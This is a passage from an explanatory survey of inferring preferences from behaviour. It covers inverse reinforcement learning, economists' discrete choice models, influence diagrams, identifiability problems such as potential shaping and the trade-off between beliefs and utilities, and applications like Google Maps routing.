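A decision between options worth 1 and 0 now has a value of log(e + 1) = 1.31, which is more than the better option is worth. This value is the 0.73 that the agent gets on average plus 0.58 for the entropy of its choice, which the formula counts as a benefit.

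To find the rewards, the algorithm starts from a guess, solves these equations, and computes how often each feature would occur. It raises the weight of features that occur too rarely in the model, lowers the weight of the others, and repeats. In the 2008 version, entropy also included the randomness of the environment, which, according to Rawat and Rust, biased the model towards risky actions. The later "causal" version counts only the randomness of the agent's choices.

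In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) define the entropy of a policy for a causal influence diagram, as part of a measure of how far a system pursues goals. They point out that the original method can only return a utility function that is a weighted sum of the chosen features. This does not restrict the utility function in a diagram with utility tables, because each table entry can serve as a feature that equals 1 when the entry applies and 0 otherwise. The observer would then look for utilities under which every entry applies as often in the model as in the data. This would handle inconsistent choices in a diagram with several decisions without deleting any of them.

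### The same model in economics

Economists derived the same equations in a different way. In a dynamic discrete choice model, the agent always picks the best option, but each action has an extra payoff, or shock, that varies from one occasion to the next and that only the agent sees. In an influence diagram, the shocks would be chance nodes hidden from the observer, with arrows into the decision and into a utility node. Independent Gumbel shocks (here with mean 0 and scale 1) lead to exactly the Boltzmann probabilities, as the random errors do in the binary logit model.

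Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves the equivalence step by step. The logarithm in the formula for V(s) is the expected value of the better of two options when the agent sees both shocks before choosing. The 1.31 in the example is therefore an ordinary expected utility, and the 0.58 is the average shock of the option the agent picks. Expected utility makes more sense as a motive than a taste for randomness, and Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their policies.

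The two accounts predict the same behaviour, so, as Kang notes, we can't distinguish them from any record of states and actions. But they can lead to different advice. Suppose someone who usually takes an umbrella when the forecast is rainy leaves it behind one day. A reminder would help if this was an error, but it would be bad advice if the person had both hands full that morning.

Economists mostly use the inferred preferences to predict what people would do under conditions that have never occurred. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, so there is little data on what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated alternatives. It found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax could benefit most citizens, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

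One of the economists' shortcuts resembles a step in learning from influence diagrams. Solving the decision process again for every trial reward function is slow, so in 1993 Hotz and Miller estimated from the data how often people choose each action in each state, and used these frequencies to model all future choices. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of each action is then linear in the unknown weights. Hansen and colleagues do the same when they replace a later decision node with a chance node based on the observed choices.

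### Translating between the two

An influence diagram can represent any Markov decision process with a fixed number of steps. Each step has a chance node for the state, a decision node for the action and a utility node for the reward. Arrows run from the state to the decision, the utility node and the next state, and from the decision to the next state. The utility tables are the same at every step, apart from the discount factor.

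With three states and ten steps, the observer has to learn 3 reward entries if all the steps share one table, and 30 if each step has its own. With separate tables, watching the cat for ten hours would teach the observer nothing about the eleventh, which would have three new entries. To make the steps share a table, the observer writes the usual inequalities for all 30 entries, multiplies each coefficient by the discount for its step, and adds up the ten coefficients for each state, which keeps the inequalities linear.

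Sharing one reward for a place across all hours assumes that the agent values the place equally at every hour, which it may not. For example, a cat that likes the kitchen only at feeding time has no single reward for the kitchen. The modeller can fix this by including the hour in the state, but 24 hours and three places give 72 states, which removes most of the benefit of sharing.

An influence diagram also has a finite number of steps, whereas many decision processes go on indefinitely. With γ = 0.9, the steps after the tenth still carry 35% of the total weight, and the remainder drops below 1% only after 44 steps. An agent in the shortened problem may behave differently near the end, when its actions have few consequences left.

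The translation from a diagram to a Markov decision process uses histories as states. A history lists everything the agent has observed and done so far, so earlier states add no information. The game with two doors has one state at the start, four after the player has chosen a door and seen the light, and 24 after the player has pressed a button and received a prize. The reward is 0 until the end and then equals the utility of the prize.

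This works for any diagram, but it loses the convenience of Markov decision processes. No history occurs twice in the same game, so the observer can't learn from seeing the agent return to a state. If each of the 24 final histories had its own reward, the observer would also have to infer 24 rewards instead of one for each of the three prizes. The number of histories also grows exponentially with the number of choices. A process with three states and two actions can have about 30 million histories by the tenth choice if every action can lead to every state.

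Histories are still useful when the agent can't see everything. MacDermott and colleagues describe a mouse that doesn't know its own position or the cheese's, but can smell which direction the cheese is in. In an influence diagram, an arrow runs to the decision from the smell but not from the positions. A standard Markov decision process would let the mouse see the positions. To avoid this, the modeller can define the state as either the history of smells or the mouse's probabilities for the possible positions.

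### Attitudes to risk

Suppose an agent can choose between $50 for certain and an even chance of $0 or $100. If the reward is the amount of money, both options have an expected total of $50, so the agent is indifferent. Many people would refuse the gamble, though. An influence diagram with a utility table for the final amount can explain the refusal, for example with utilities of 0, 0.7 and 1 for $0, $50 and $100.

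For a single choice, inverse reinforcement learning could do the same by treating the three outcomes as states and learning a reward of 0.7 for the middle one. It is restrictive when the agent receives several payments, because rewards add up. Another 50 is then worth the same to an agent that already has 1,000 as to one that has nothing.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate this with a choice between a safe 50 and a gamble that pays 0 or 150. They expect most people to take the safe option if they have earned nothing so far, and the gamble if they have already earned 1,000. If the gamble's two outcomes are equally likely, a utility equal to the square root of total earnings produces these choices. For someone who has earned nothing, the safe option has a utility of 7.07 and the gamble an expected utility of 6.12.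 For someone who has earned 1,000, the figures are 32.40 and 32.77. The state is the same in both cases, so a policy that depends only on the state can't produce both choices.

Lazzati and Metelli model an agent that maximises the expected value of U(total reward). They assume the observer knows the reward function and has to learn U, which must increase with the total. To find the best policy for a given U, they include the reward accumulated so far in the state. The number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so they round the rewards to a grid.

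"Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes" offers two algorithms. CATY-UL tests a proposed utility function by comparing the agent's expected utility with the best achievable one, and accepts the function if the shortfall is small enough. TRACTOR-UL searches for a utility function that fits the agent's behaviour. At each step, it computes the best policy for its current guess, lowers the utility of total rewards that this policy reaches more often than the agent did, and raises the utility of those it reaches less often. It then adjusts the result so that utility still increases with total reward.

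To test the model, they asked 15 members of their lab what they would do at each point of a five-step problem, given what they had earned so far. Ten gave answers that depended on their earnings, so a policy based on the state alone would misdescribe them, even in such a small problem. But the group was small, the choices were hypothetical, and someone's answers can depend on earnings without following from any single utility function.

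TRACTOR-UL converged fastest on these answers with very large steps. Lazzati and Metelli think this is partly because many utility functions fit choices from a single environment. They prove that two functions that fit equally well can lead to entirely different policies once the probabilities or rewards change. Observing the same agent in several environments reduces this ambiguity. In simulations, the search needed more steps when there were more environments, while more states and actions only made each step slower.

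Influence diagrams do not avoid the restriction automatically, since they usually add up their utility nodes. To represent a changing attitude to risk, the modeller needs one utility node that depends on the total, or on everything that contributes to it. In Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's example of such a utility, an agent collects gold coins in a maze with traps, and its utility is the logarithm of the number of coins if it gets out and 0 if it doesn't. A diagram can represent this with a single table that depends on the number of coins and whether the agent escapes.

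### Inference on the world's road network

The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning is *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023). The states are about 200 million road segments, and the actions are turns. The researchers learned a reward function with 360 million parameters from 110 million recorded trips. Training took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor, spread over many machines. They divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each.

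Route quality improved by 16 to 24%. The share of trips on which the recommended route exactly matched the one the driver took rose from 43% with hand-tuned penalties to 50% for driving worldwide, and from 45% to 56% for mopeds and other two-wheelers in the test cities.

The application also shows why someone might learn a reward function instead of imitating drivers. A policy has to specify the turn at every junction for every possible destination. The reward for a road segment is the same wherever the driver is going, so Google can compute it once, store it and then find the best route with an ordinary search.

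Slightly more than half of the gain came from learning a separate reward for every link in the network. In the nine test cities, exact matches for driving rose from 42.7% with the hand-tuned penalties to 46.3% with a neural network that used features such as distance, speed limit and road type, and to 50.3% with the separate rewards added. Some of these rewards correct mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the data marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned a large positive reward for that road. Inferred values therefore reflect errors in the model of the world as well as people's preferences.

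The choice of error model made little difference. With the same reward model, exact matches were 49.9% for the Bayesian method, 50.1% for maximum entropy and 50.3% for a new method that treats the driver's next ten choices as random and the rest as perfect. The disagreement about how agents value their future choices, which looked large in the example with 1, 0.73 and 1.31, hardly affects recommended routes.

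Two features make this application easier than most. A given turn always leads to the same road, so the model contains no chance events and doesn't need to account for attitudes to risk. The trips also come from people who were using the app's navigation, and some of them were probably following its earlier advice, so a match with their routes is weaker evidence that the model captures their preferences.

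Other methods do not need transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust describe work by Lee and colleagues on people who read serialised fiction and decide after each episode whether to pay for the next. Nobody could write down a probability distribution for the text of the next episode, so the method uses the sequences of episodes that readers actually encountered. The estimates suggest that a publisher should charge for the most engaging episodes and leave weaker ones free, so that readers get through them. A drawback of the method is that it assumes readers have accurate expectations about what comes next.

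### Problems that suit each method

| | Influence diagram with unknown utilities | Inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| What the observer must know | The graph, its probabilities and what the agent sees at each decision | The states, actions and discount factor, and either the transition probabilities or a record of transitions |
| Decisions | One-off, or a short fixed sequence | Repeated, with the same states recurring |
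| Hidden information | Leave out the arrow into the decision | Standard version assumes that the agent sees the state; otherwise histories or beliefs serve as states |
| Structure of the utility | A separate table for each utility node, usually added up | One reward function shared by all steps |
| Attitude to risk | Any, if one table covers the final outcome | Neutral about total reward, unless the observer adds a utility function as Lazzati and Metelli do |
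| Size of problem | Four decisions and 121 utility entries were too many for FLUF and took Utility Iteration 16 hours | 200 million states in a road network without chance |
| Algorithms | Linear programming, imputation, sampling from a posterior | Linear programming, sampling from a posterior, maximum causal entropy, economists' likelihood methods, neural networks |

The difference in size is partly due to investment. Hansen and colleagues ran their experiments in 2005, while Google had a large cluster of graphics processors. The difference is also partly inherent, because under no-forgetting each decision multiplies the number of contexts in a diagram, while a Markov decision process keeps the same states however long it runs.

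The choice between prenatal tests is close to an ideal use of an influence diagram. A woman makes it once or a few times in her life, she can't observe the condition of the fetus directly, and her attitude to a small risk of miscarriage is what an adviser needs to know. A Markov decision process for this problem would be a list of histories with no repetition to exploit. However, one decision yields only a few inequalities on her utilities, so the observer depends heavily on a prior or on further questions.

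Inverse reinforcement learning does best with behaviour like a commuter's choice of route. The commuter knows the roads and makes similar choices thousands of times, and the same considerations apply on every trip. An influence diagram with separate utility tables for each junction on each trip would waste nearly all of this data.

Some problems fall between the two. An oil company that drills dozens of sites faces a new diagram at each one, with different geology and odds, but presumably values money the same way throughout. An observer can share one utility table across all the diagrams, just as inverse reinforcement learning shares one reward function across steps. The company may be easier to learn from than the cat, because the observer sees it choose at different odds at each new site.

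## What choices cannot reveal when beliefs are known

An oil company's drilling decisions reveal more of its preferences each time it faces a site with different odds, but some preferences stay hidden however many sites it drills. Data of a given kind identify a utility function if an unlimited amount of them would determine everything about it except its scale and zero point. If two utility functions lead to exactly the same behaviour, no algorithm can tell them apart, even with more data of that kind. A prior can favour one of them, but only on grounds other than those data. Several such ambiguities remain even if the observer knows all the agent's probabilities.

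### What the decision cannot affect

Suppose the person in the umbrella problem also dislikes rain itself, and loses h units of utility on every rainy day, whether or not they get wet. Without a forecast, the expected utility is −1 − 0.3h for taking the umbrella and −0.3w − 0.3h for leaving it. The h term is the same for both options, so it doesn't affect the choice. A forecast changes the probability of rain from 0.3, but the new probability also applies to both options, so no number of umbrella choices will reveal h.

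In the textbook version of the problem, the best outcome is a dry day without the umbrella, with a utility of 100. If we add 50 to the utilities of both rainy outcomes, the best outcome becomes a walk in the rain under an umbrella, at 120. The person who prefers dry days and the person who loves rain both take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 53%. The difference between them matters for advice about where to live, but not for advice about umbrellas. To tell them apart, an observer would have to see them make a choice that affects the weather they get, such as where to go on holiday.

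Likewise, in any influence diagram, a term that depends only on variables the agent cannot influence adds the same amount to every option, so choices cannot reveal it. The oil prospector's utility tables have eight entries, but choices give information about only four quantities: the cost of the test, and the benefit of drilling over walking away for each of the three amounts of oil. Setting the value of walking away to 0 in all three cases is a convention. A prospector who would hate to leave a soaking hole to a rival does not value walking away from it at 0, but no decision about testing or drilling would show this.

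### From a region to a point

A fixed set of decision problems usually narrows the utilities only to a region, as the three forecasts did, and choices at new odds can shrink that region. Let the best outcome have utility 1 and the worst 0. If someone chooses a sure alternative over a gamble between these outcomes when the chance of the best is 50%, but chooses the gamble at 60%, the sure alternative has a utility between 0.5 and 0.6. Their choice at 55% halves this interval, and ten such halvings reduce its width to about 0.0001.

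*Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that even many varied choices don't guarantee that the utility function can be recovered without further conditions. In its counterexample, the analyst has the person's preferences exactly right but represents them by a sequence of ever flatter utility functions. Each function fits every choice, yet the sequence converges to a constant, which represents someone indifferent between all options. Requiring the functions to have the same overall size doesn't prevent this, because adding a constant can make up the size.

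Their positive result concerns options that pay lotteries over money, where the lottery may depend on an uncertain state of the world. It holds under these conditions:

- The person's preferences are continuous, and the person never prefers an option that pays less in every state.
- The person follows expected utility theory when the lottery is the same in every state.
- The analyst gives the smallest amount of money utility 0 and the largest utility 1.
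- The experiment asks about pairs of options that eventually come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and it covers every pair of the options it uses.

Utility functions that meet the same conditions and explain all the choices so far then converge to the true one. Money matters because the analyst knows in advance that more of it is better. With three unrelated prizes, the analyst has no such ordering in advance, but halving intervals still works once the analyst knows which prize is best and which is worst.

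Chambers and colleagues also allow for mistakes. The probability of a mistake can vary almost arbitrarily from one pair of options to another, as long as the person picks the better option more than half the time by some minimum margin. Unlike the Boltzmann choice rule, this assumption doesn't specify how quickly mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. But it requires the margin even when one option is only slightly better, where the Boltzmann rule makes the choice almost a coin toss. The analyst picks the utility function that explains the most choices, and this estimate converges to the truth if the pairs come up at random and utility cannot change too abruptly. However, the bound on the error shrinks slowly. Halving it takes 16 times as many choices if two numbers describe each option, and about 1,000 times as many if five do. The result also excludes the person who forgets the umbrella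 six times out of ten, since that person errs more than half the time.

Someone who only watches everyday behaviour can't arrange such an experiment and must rely on the odds the person happens to face.

### Scale against rationality

Under the Boltzmann rule, one record of inconsistent umbrella choices gave estimates of 2.5 for β and 5.4 for w, but these relied on the convention that carrying the umbrella has a disutility of 1. The record determines only the products of β and each disutility, which are 2.5 for carrying the umbrella and 13.5 for getting wet. Someone with a β of 5 and disutilities of 0.5 and 2.7 would behave exactly the same way.

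The economists' version has the same ambiguity. The formula that Rawat and Rust give divides the values of the options by the size of the random shocks, so doubling both leaves the predicted choices unchanged. An observer therefore cannot tell from behaviour whether a person cares more or chooses more carefully. If someone's choices become more erratic after a sleepless night, the observer can attribute this to a lower β only by assuming that the utilities stayed the same.

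This ambiguity does not affect predictions about the same person in the same frame of mind. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, remove it by assuming that the observer knows the rationality parameter, which is why they can speak of recovering a reward function up to a constant rather than up to a constant and a scale.

### Potential shaping

In a Markov decision process, an action can be attractive because of its immediate reward or because of where it leads, and behaviour does not fully separate the two. Take any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and change the reward for action a in state s from r(s, a) to

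r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ · Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) · Φ(s′).

This change, known as potential shaping, subtracts γΦ(s′) from the reward on the step that leads to state s′ and adds Φ(s′) to the reward one step later. Discounting reduces the value of the later Φ(s′) to γΦ(s′), so the two cancel. Only Φ(s₀) from the first step remains, so shaping adds another term that no decision can affect.

Kang proves the same for an agent that follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. Shaping raises the value Q(s, a) of every action in a state by Φ(s), so the state's value V(s) also rises by Φ(s). The probability of an action is exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), so the two increases cancel.

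The converse takes only a little more algebra. Since log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, the reward must be

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ · Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′).

The observer knows everything on the right except V. Cao and colleagues prove that every possible V gives exactly one reward function that produces the observed behaviour. Subtracting the equations for two reward functions that produce the same behaviour shows that they differ by potential shaping, with Φ equal to the difference between their values of V. So if the observer knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the rationality parameter, even unlimited behaviour identifies the reward function only up to potential shaping. Kang credits the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with the first version of this theorem, from 2002.

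Counting the unknowns gives the same result. The cat that moves between kitchen, hall and garden has two options in the kitchen, three in the hall and two in the garden, so there are seven rewards to find. The choice probabilities in each room sum to 1, so only four of the seven are independent. That leaves three numbers undetermined, which are the values of V in the three rooms.

The ambiguity remains in more general settings. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theorem to continuous states and actions, and adds that behaviour reveals nothing about cases that never arise. Even knowing the total reward of every possible course of events would not remove the ambiguity. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), reward functions that agree on all these totals can still differ by shaping with a potential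 that is 0 at the start, and on transitions that can't occur. The ambiguity also remains when discounting is not exponential. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), shaping takes one form for naive agents such as Alice, who walked into the doughnut shop, and another for agents such as Beth, who foresee their own reversals.

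### Normalisations

Economists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state, called the anchor action. If that reward is 0 and a_s is the anchor action in state s, the equation for r becomes

V(s) = γ · Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a_s) · V(s′) − log π(a_s | s).

Each state has one such equation, and together the equations have a unique solution for V, which then gives all the other rewards. Kang calls the assumption "a normalization, not a restriction", while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both descriptions are fair, because the assumption never prevents the model from fitting the observed behaviour, but the model can make wrong predictions about a changed environment if the anchor's true reward isn't 0. The assumption is most credible when the anchor means leaving the problem, as when a reader gives up on a serialised novel.

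Machine-learning researchers often assume instead that the reward depends only on the state. This assumption identifies the reward up to a constant if the actions lead to sufficiently different places. The cat's moves meet this condition, so if the cat followed the Boltzmann rule and cared only about where it was, its choices would reveal the relative rewards of all three rooms. The perfectly reliable cat's choices were consistent with any kitchen reward up to 0.9, because it never made the occasional mistakes that show how close two options are.

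The assumption rules out any reward attached to an action itself, such as the nuisance of carrying an umbrella. Some algorithms also need further conditions. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains a classifier to tell the agent's behaviour from a model's, and builds potential shaping into the classifier to separate the shaping from the reward. Kang shows that this recovers the true reward only if the assumption holds, the environment is deterministic, its states are sufficiently connected and the training reaches an exact optimum.

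### When the effects of actions change

Suppose a cat has a feeder with two levers. An hour after pressing the left lever, it finds food in its bowl, and an hour after pressing the right one, it finds the bowl empty. Either way, it is back at the levers an hour later. With β = 1, the cat presses the left lever 71% of the time. It may enjoy pressing that lever, with a reward of 0.9, or enjoy the food, with a reward of 1 that discounting reduces to 0.9. These two reward functions differ by potential shaping, with a potential of 1 when the bowl is full and 0 otherwise, so they predict the same behaviour as long as the feeder works this way.

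Now someone swaps the levers' effects. If the cat enjoys pressing the left lever, it will still choose that lever 71% of the time, but if it enjoys the food, it will do so only 29% of the time. An observer who had picked the wrong reward function could not have detected the mistake from the earlier choices, because that function fit them perfectly.

Rawat and Rust give an extreme case in which an observer sets the reward of each action to the logarithm of its observed probability. This fits any behaviour perfectly, but it makes V equal to 0 in every state of every environment, so it predicts that the agent will behave as before even if the effects of its actions change. Robert Lucas criticised economic forecasting on similar grounds in 1976. He argued that people adapt their decisions to a new government policy, so a model of their old decisions predicts the policy's effects poorly.

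The same problem arises with robots. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot after it had learned to walk from demonstrations. A method whose learned reward depended on how the original body moved failed completely, but the robot developed a new crawling gait when it used a reward that adversarial inverse reinforcement learning had separated from the shaping term.

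Some predictions are safe despite the ambiguity. If the levers keep their effects and the owner adds a treat of known value for pressing the right one, both of the cat's possible reward functions predict the same response, since they still differ only by shaping. Predictions may be wrong when the actions' effects change.

### Watching the agent in more than one environment

The swap also lets the observer separate the value of pressing the left lever from the value of the food. Before the swap, the logarithm of the odds that the cat presses the left lever is the sum of the two values. Afterwards, it is the value of pressing the lever minus the value of the food. If the cat presses the left lever 71% of the time before the swap and 57% afterwards, the log odds fall from 0.9 to 0.3, so pressing the lever is worth 0.6 to the cat and the food is worth 0.3.

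Cao and colleagues prove more generally that behaviour in two environments with the same reward function identifies that function up to a constant if the environments differ enough in their transition probabilities or discount factors. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains when a pair of environments fails to identify the reward. If shaping with one potential in the first environment and another potential in the second produces the same new reward function, the observer can't tell it from the original. Environments that barely differ enough are of little practical use, because small errors in the estimated choice probabilities cause large errors in the inferred rewards.

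A deadline can replace a second environment. If the reward for each action stays the same at every step, the agent's choices change as the end approaches only because less time remains. Cao and colleagues show that these changes can identify the reward up to a constant if the observer knows the value of the final state and the agent's actions can lead to sufficiently varied histories.

An observer who can choose the environments needs less data. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) consider a laboratory that can cheaply change the friction or weight of objects but has to pay a skilled operator for each demonstration. Their algorithm observes the operator in each environment in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly selects the environment that would reveal most about the parts of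 the reward that are still uncertain and affect behaviour in other environments. In their experiments, it needed as few as a fifth of the demonstrations that other methods needed to learn equally transferable rewards. The algorithm assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

### Acting on a partly identified reward

When no further data are available, most methods pick one reward function from the feasible set and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, recommend choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss over the whole set. The user can also judge from the size of that loss whether the data are good enough for the purpose.

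In one simulated example, an agent called Alice values three kinds of object on a road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The task is to estimate how much more she would gain by always steering right than by always steering left, and the true difference is 0.39. After one demonstration and five comparisons, the reward functions that fit the feedback give differences ranging from −0.62 to 1.02. The Rob-ReL algorithm returns the midpoint, 0.2, with a maximum error of 0.82. This is half the maximum error of an arbitrary choice from the feasible set, which could be wrong by as much as 1.64. However, the range includes 0, so the six pieces of feedback do not determine whether Alice would rather steer right or left.

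The approach needs no prior, but it compares losses under different utility functions, so its advice depends on how we scale them. For example, the person whose w lies between 2.87 and 11.89 might face a 17% chance of rain. If carrying the umbrella lowers utility by 1, advising them to take it loses at most 0.51 and advising them to leave it loses at most 1.02, so the robust advice is to take it. If we instead say that getting wet lowers utility by 1, carrying the umbrella lowers it by between 0.084 and 0.349. The largest losses are then 0.18 for taking the umbrella and 0.09 for leaving it, so the robust advice is to leave it. Lazzati and Metelli's scaling convention is to keep all rewards between 0 and 1.

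### When the model of behaviour is wrong

All of these results assume that the observer has the right model of how the agent chooses. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask whether a slightly wrong model can still yield a mostly accurate reward function. They derive exact conditions for this for the standard models of behaviour, and note that few earlier studies had examined the question.

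The earlier findings they survey are mixed. Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that wrong models of behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrink as the model improves. Freedman and colleagues found in 2020 that a mistake about which options the agent had is catastrophic in some cases. For example, if someone leaves home without an umbrella on rainy mornings because it is at the office, an observer who doesn't know this will conclude that the person hardly minds getting wet, and seeing more such mornings will only strengthen that conclusion.

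Other mistakes have limited effects. Villin and colleagues show that if the observer assumes the wrong rationality parameter, their guarantees still hold with an additional error proportional to how far the agent falls short of the behaviour the model expects. A possible remedy is to learn the model of behaviour from data along with the reward, but Shah and colleagues had serious practical difficulties when they tried this in 2019, and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that it cannot work without further assumptions. Skalse and Abate also cite Viano and colleagues, who study observers with the wrong transition probabilities and present an algorithm that should tolerate some of these errors.

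## When the agent's beliefs are unknown

An observer who is wrong about an agent's probabilities will misread even consistent choices. If carrying an umbrella has a disutility of 1, getting wet has a disutility of w, and the agent believes the chance of rain is q, then taking the umbrella implies that w is more than 1/q. This lower bound is 3.33 if q is 0.3, but 1.67 if q is 0.6. An observer who doesn't know q learns only that q times w is more than 1.

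### Trading beliefs against utilities

The same trade-off exists in every decision problem where the agent can't influence the uncertain state s. The expected utility of option a is Σ_s p(s) · u(s, a), so the probabilities and utilities affect choices only through their products. Pick any positive factor k(s) for each state, multiply the state's probability by it, and divide the state's utilities by it:

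p′(s) = k(s) · p(s) / Z,

u′(s, a) = u(s, a) / k(s),

where Z = Σ_s k(s) · p(s) makes the new probabilities sum to 1. The factors cancel, so every option's new expected utility is its old one divided by Z. Since Z is the same for all options, their ranking stays the same.

In the umbrella problem, a factor of 2 for rain and 4/7 for dry weather changes a believed 0.3 chance of rain to 0.6.

| | Original person | Rescaled person |
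|---|---|---|
| Believed chance of rain | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Take the umbrella, rain | −1 | −0.5 |
| Leave it, rain | −5 | −2.5 |
| Take the umbrella, dry | −1 | −1.75 |
| Leave it, dry | 0 | 0 |
| Expected utility of taking it | −1 | −1 |
| Expected utility of leaving it | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The rescaled person finds an umbrella more of a nuisance on dry days than on wet ones. An observer could rule this person out by assuming that the burden of carrying an umbrella doesn't depend on the weather, but someone who believes the chance of rain is 0.6, always loses 1 by carrying the umbrella and loses 2.14 by getting wet would still make the same choices as the original person. Forecasts don't help tell these two apart, because a forecast multiplies the odds of rain by the same number for both of them.

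### Measuring beliefs with bets

Decision theorists have long hoped to measure people's beliefs by offering them bets, but choices between bets also depend on how much people value the prize in each outcome. Suppose someone is indifferent between winning a prize if it rains tomorrow and winning the same prize if it stays dry. This implies that they give rain a probability of 1/2 if they value the prize equally in either case, but 1/3 if it is worth twice as much to them on a rainy day, perhaps because they would spend it on a taxi.

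Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, explains why this difficulty affects even the standard theory of subjective probability. Leonard Savage's axioms give every consistent decision maker exactly one set of probabilities only if the utility of a prize is the same in every state, and choices cannot test this assumption.

Choices can refute the assumption that a prize's utility is the same in every state if the state changes the ranking of prizes, but not if it changes only how much they matter. If someone prefers an umbrella to sunglasses in the rain and sunglasses to an umbrella in the sun, their ranking depends on the weather, which violates the axioms. But dividing all the utilities in a state by a positive number leaves the ranking within that state unchanged, so the rescaled utilities satisfy every axiom that the original ones did.

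Even the choice of currency can change the inferred probability. In an example that Baccelli takes from Schervish and colleagues, two currencies have equal value if some event happens, but the second is worth twice as much as the first if it doesn't. Someone who is indifferent between betting a small sum of the first currency on the event and betting the same sum against it seems to give the event a probability of 1/2. If we express the same bets in the second currency and assume that its value is constant, the inferred probability is 1/3. We have no more reason to assume constant value for one currency than for the other.

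According to Baccelli, the usual view is that choices reveal beliefs only if the decision maker can influence the uncertain event, but Baccelli argues that under some assumptions choices can identify beliefs without influence. Influence helps because the rescaling relies on Z being the same for every option. If one option changes the probabilities, as revising for an exam changes the chance of passing, Z differs between options and the rescaling may change the person's choice. Influence may not be sufficient if utilities can depend on the option itself, because multiplying each option's utilities by its own Z restores the ambiguity. *Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli, 2021) describes this kind of dependence as a further source of infinitely many equivalent representations.

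An observer can also ask people what they believe, but this gives up the aim of inferring everything from choices. Alternatively, the observer can start from a prior over both beliefs and utilities, as Evans and colleagues did, and use it to choose between explanations that fit the behaviour equally well.

### Reasoning about another agent with an influence diagram

Another way to avoid the trade-off is to assume that all agents start from the same probability distribution and differ only in what they have observed, as Milch and Koller (2013; originally 2000) do in *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions*. An agent's belief is then the shared distribution conditioned on that agent's observations.

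The method first solves the agent's influence diagram. It then removes the utility nodes and replaces each decision node with a chance node that gives probability 1 to the best choice in each decision context. This leaves a Bayesian network, which has only chance nodes, and the agent's action becomes evidence about the rest of the network.

For example, suppose an observer who hasn't seen the forecast watches a neighbour who has. The neighbour's w is 5, so they take the umbrella after a cloudy or rainy forecast. If the neighbour comes out with an umbrella, the observer should raise their probability of rain from 30% to 55%.

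Milch and Koller imagine a crisis in which Iraq considers buying anthrax to use against American troops. The troops have a vaccine, and the United States thinks there is an 80% chance that it works. Iraq may have tested the vaccine, and in this model it would buy anthrax only after finding that the vaccine fails. To develop a missile for the anthrax, Iraq would have to use an old plant that is prone to fires. If American satellites detect a fire there, the United States can infer that Iraq is probably developing the missile, and so has bought anthrax and knows that the vaccine doesn't work.

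One can also use the network to answer questions about the agent's beliefs. For each question, the algorithm adds a node that is true in exactly the contexts where the agent's belief passes a chosen threshold. In one version of the example, there is a 16% probability that Iraq is at least 80% sure of causing medium or high casualties. If the vaccine is ineffective, that probability rises from 16% to 80%. The time needed to build such a node grows exponentially with the number of observations relevant to the belief.

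So far, we have assumed that the observer knows the agent's utilities. Milch and Koller relax this assumption by adding a chance node for the agent's preferences, which the agent sees but the observer doesn't. In their example, the node represents whether Iraq has a high or low aversion to dealing with criminals.

We can do the same for the neighbour with the umbrella. Suppose w is equally likely to be 5 or 20. A neighbour with a w of 20 takes the umbrella after every forecast, so seeing the umbrella is now weaker evidence of rain and raises the chance of rain only to 38%. It also raises the probability that w is 20 from 50% to 68%. The observer learns about both the weather and the neighbour, and the priors determine how much about each.

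The method allows only a few possible values for each preference, because standard algorithms for solving influence diagrams can't handle a continuous one. It also works for only one decision maker and assumes that this agent reasons perfectly. The shared starting distribution is the strongest assumption. Two people's beliefs can still differ by any amount if their observations differ enough, but Milch and Koller concede that representing all the experiences that led them to disagree may be impractical. The alternative is to model one agent's uncertainty about another's probabilities, which may require modelling the other's uncertainty about the first agent's, and so on without end.

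### Uncertain decisions as better evidence

If the observer does know the probabilities, the person's uncertainty makes their preferences easier to learn. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) compare two decisions about whether to quarantine a traveller who may have a dangerous disease. If a perfectly accurate test is negative, nobody would quarantine the traveller, so the observer learns nothing about the decision-maker. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, the decision depends on how the decision-maker weighs public health against individual freedom.

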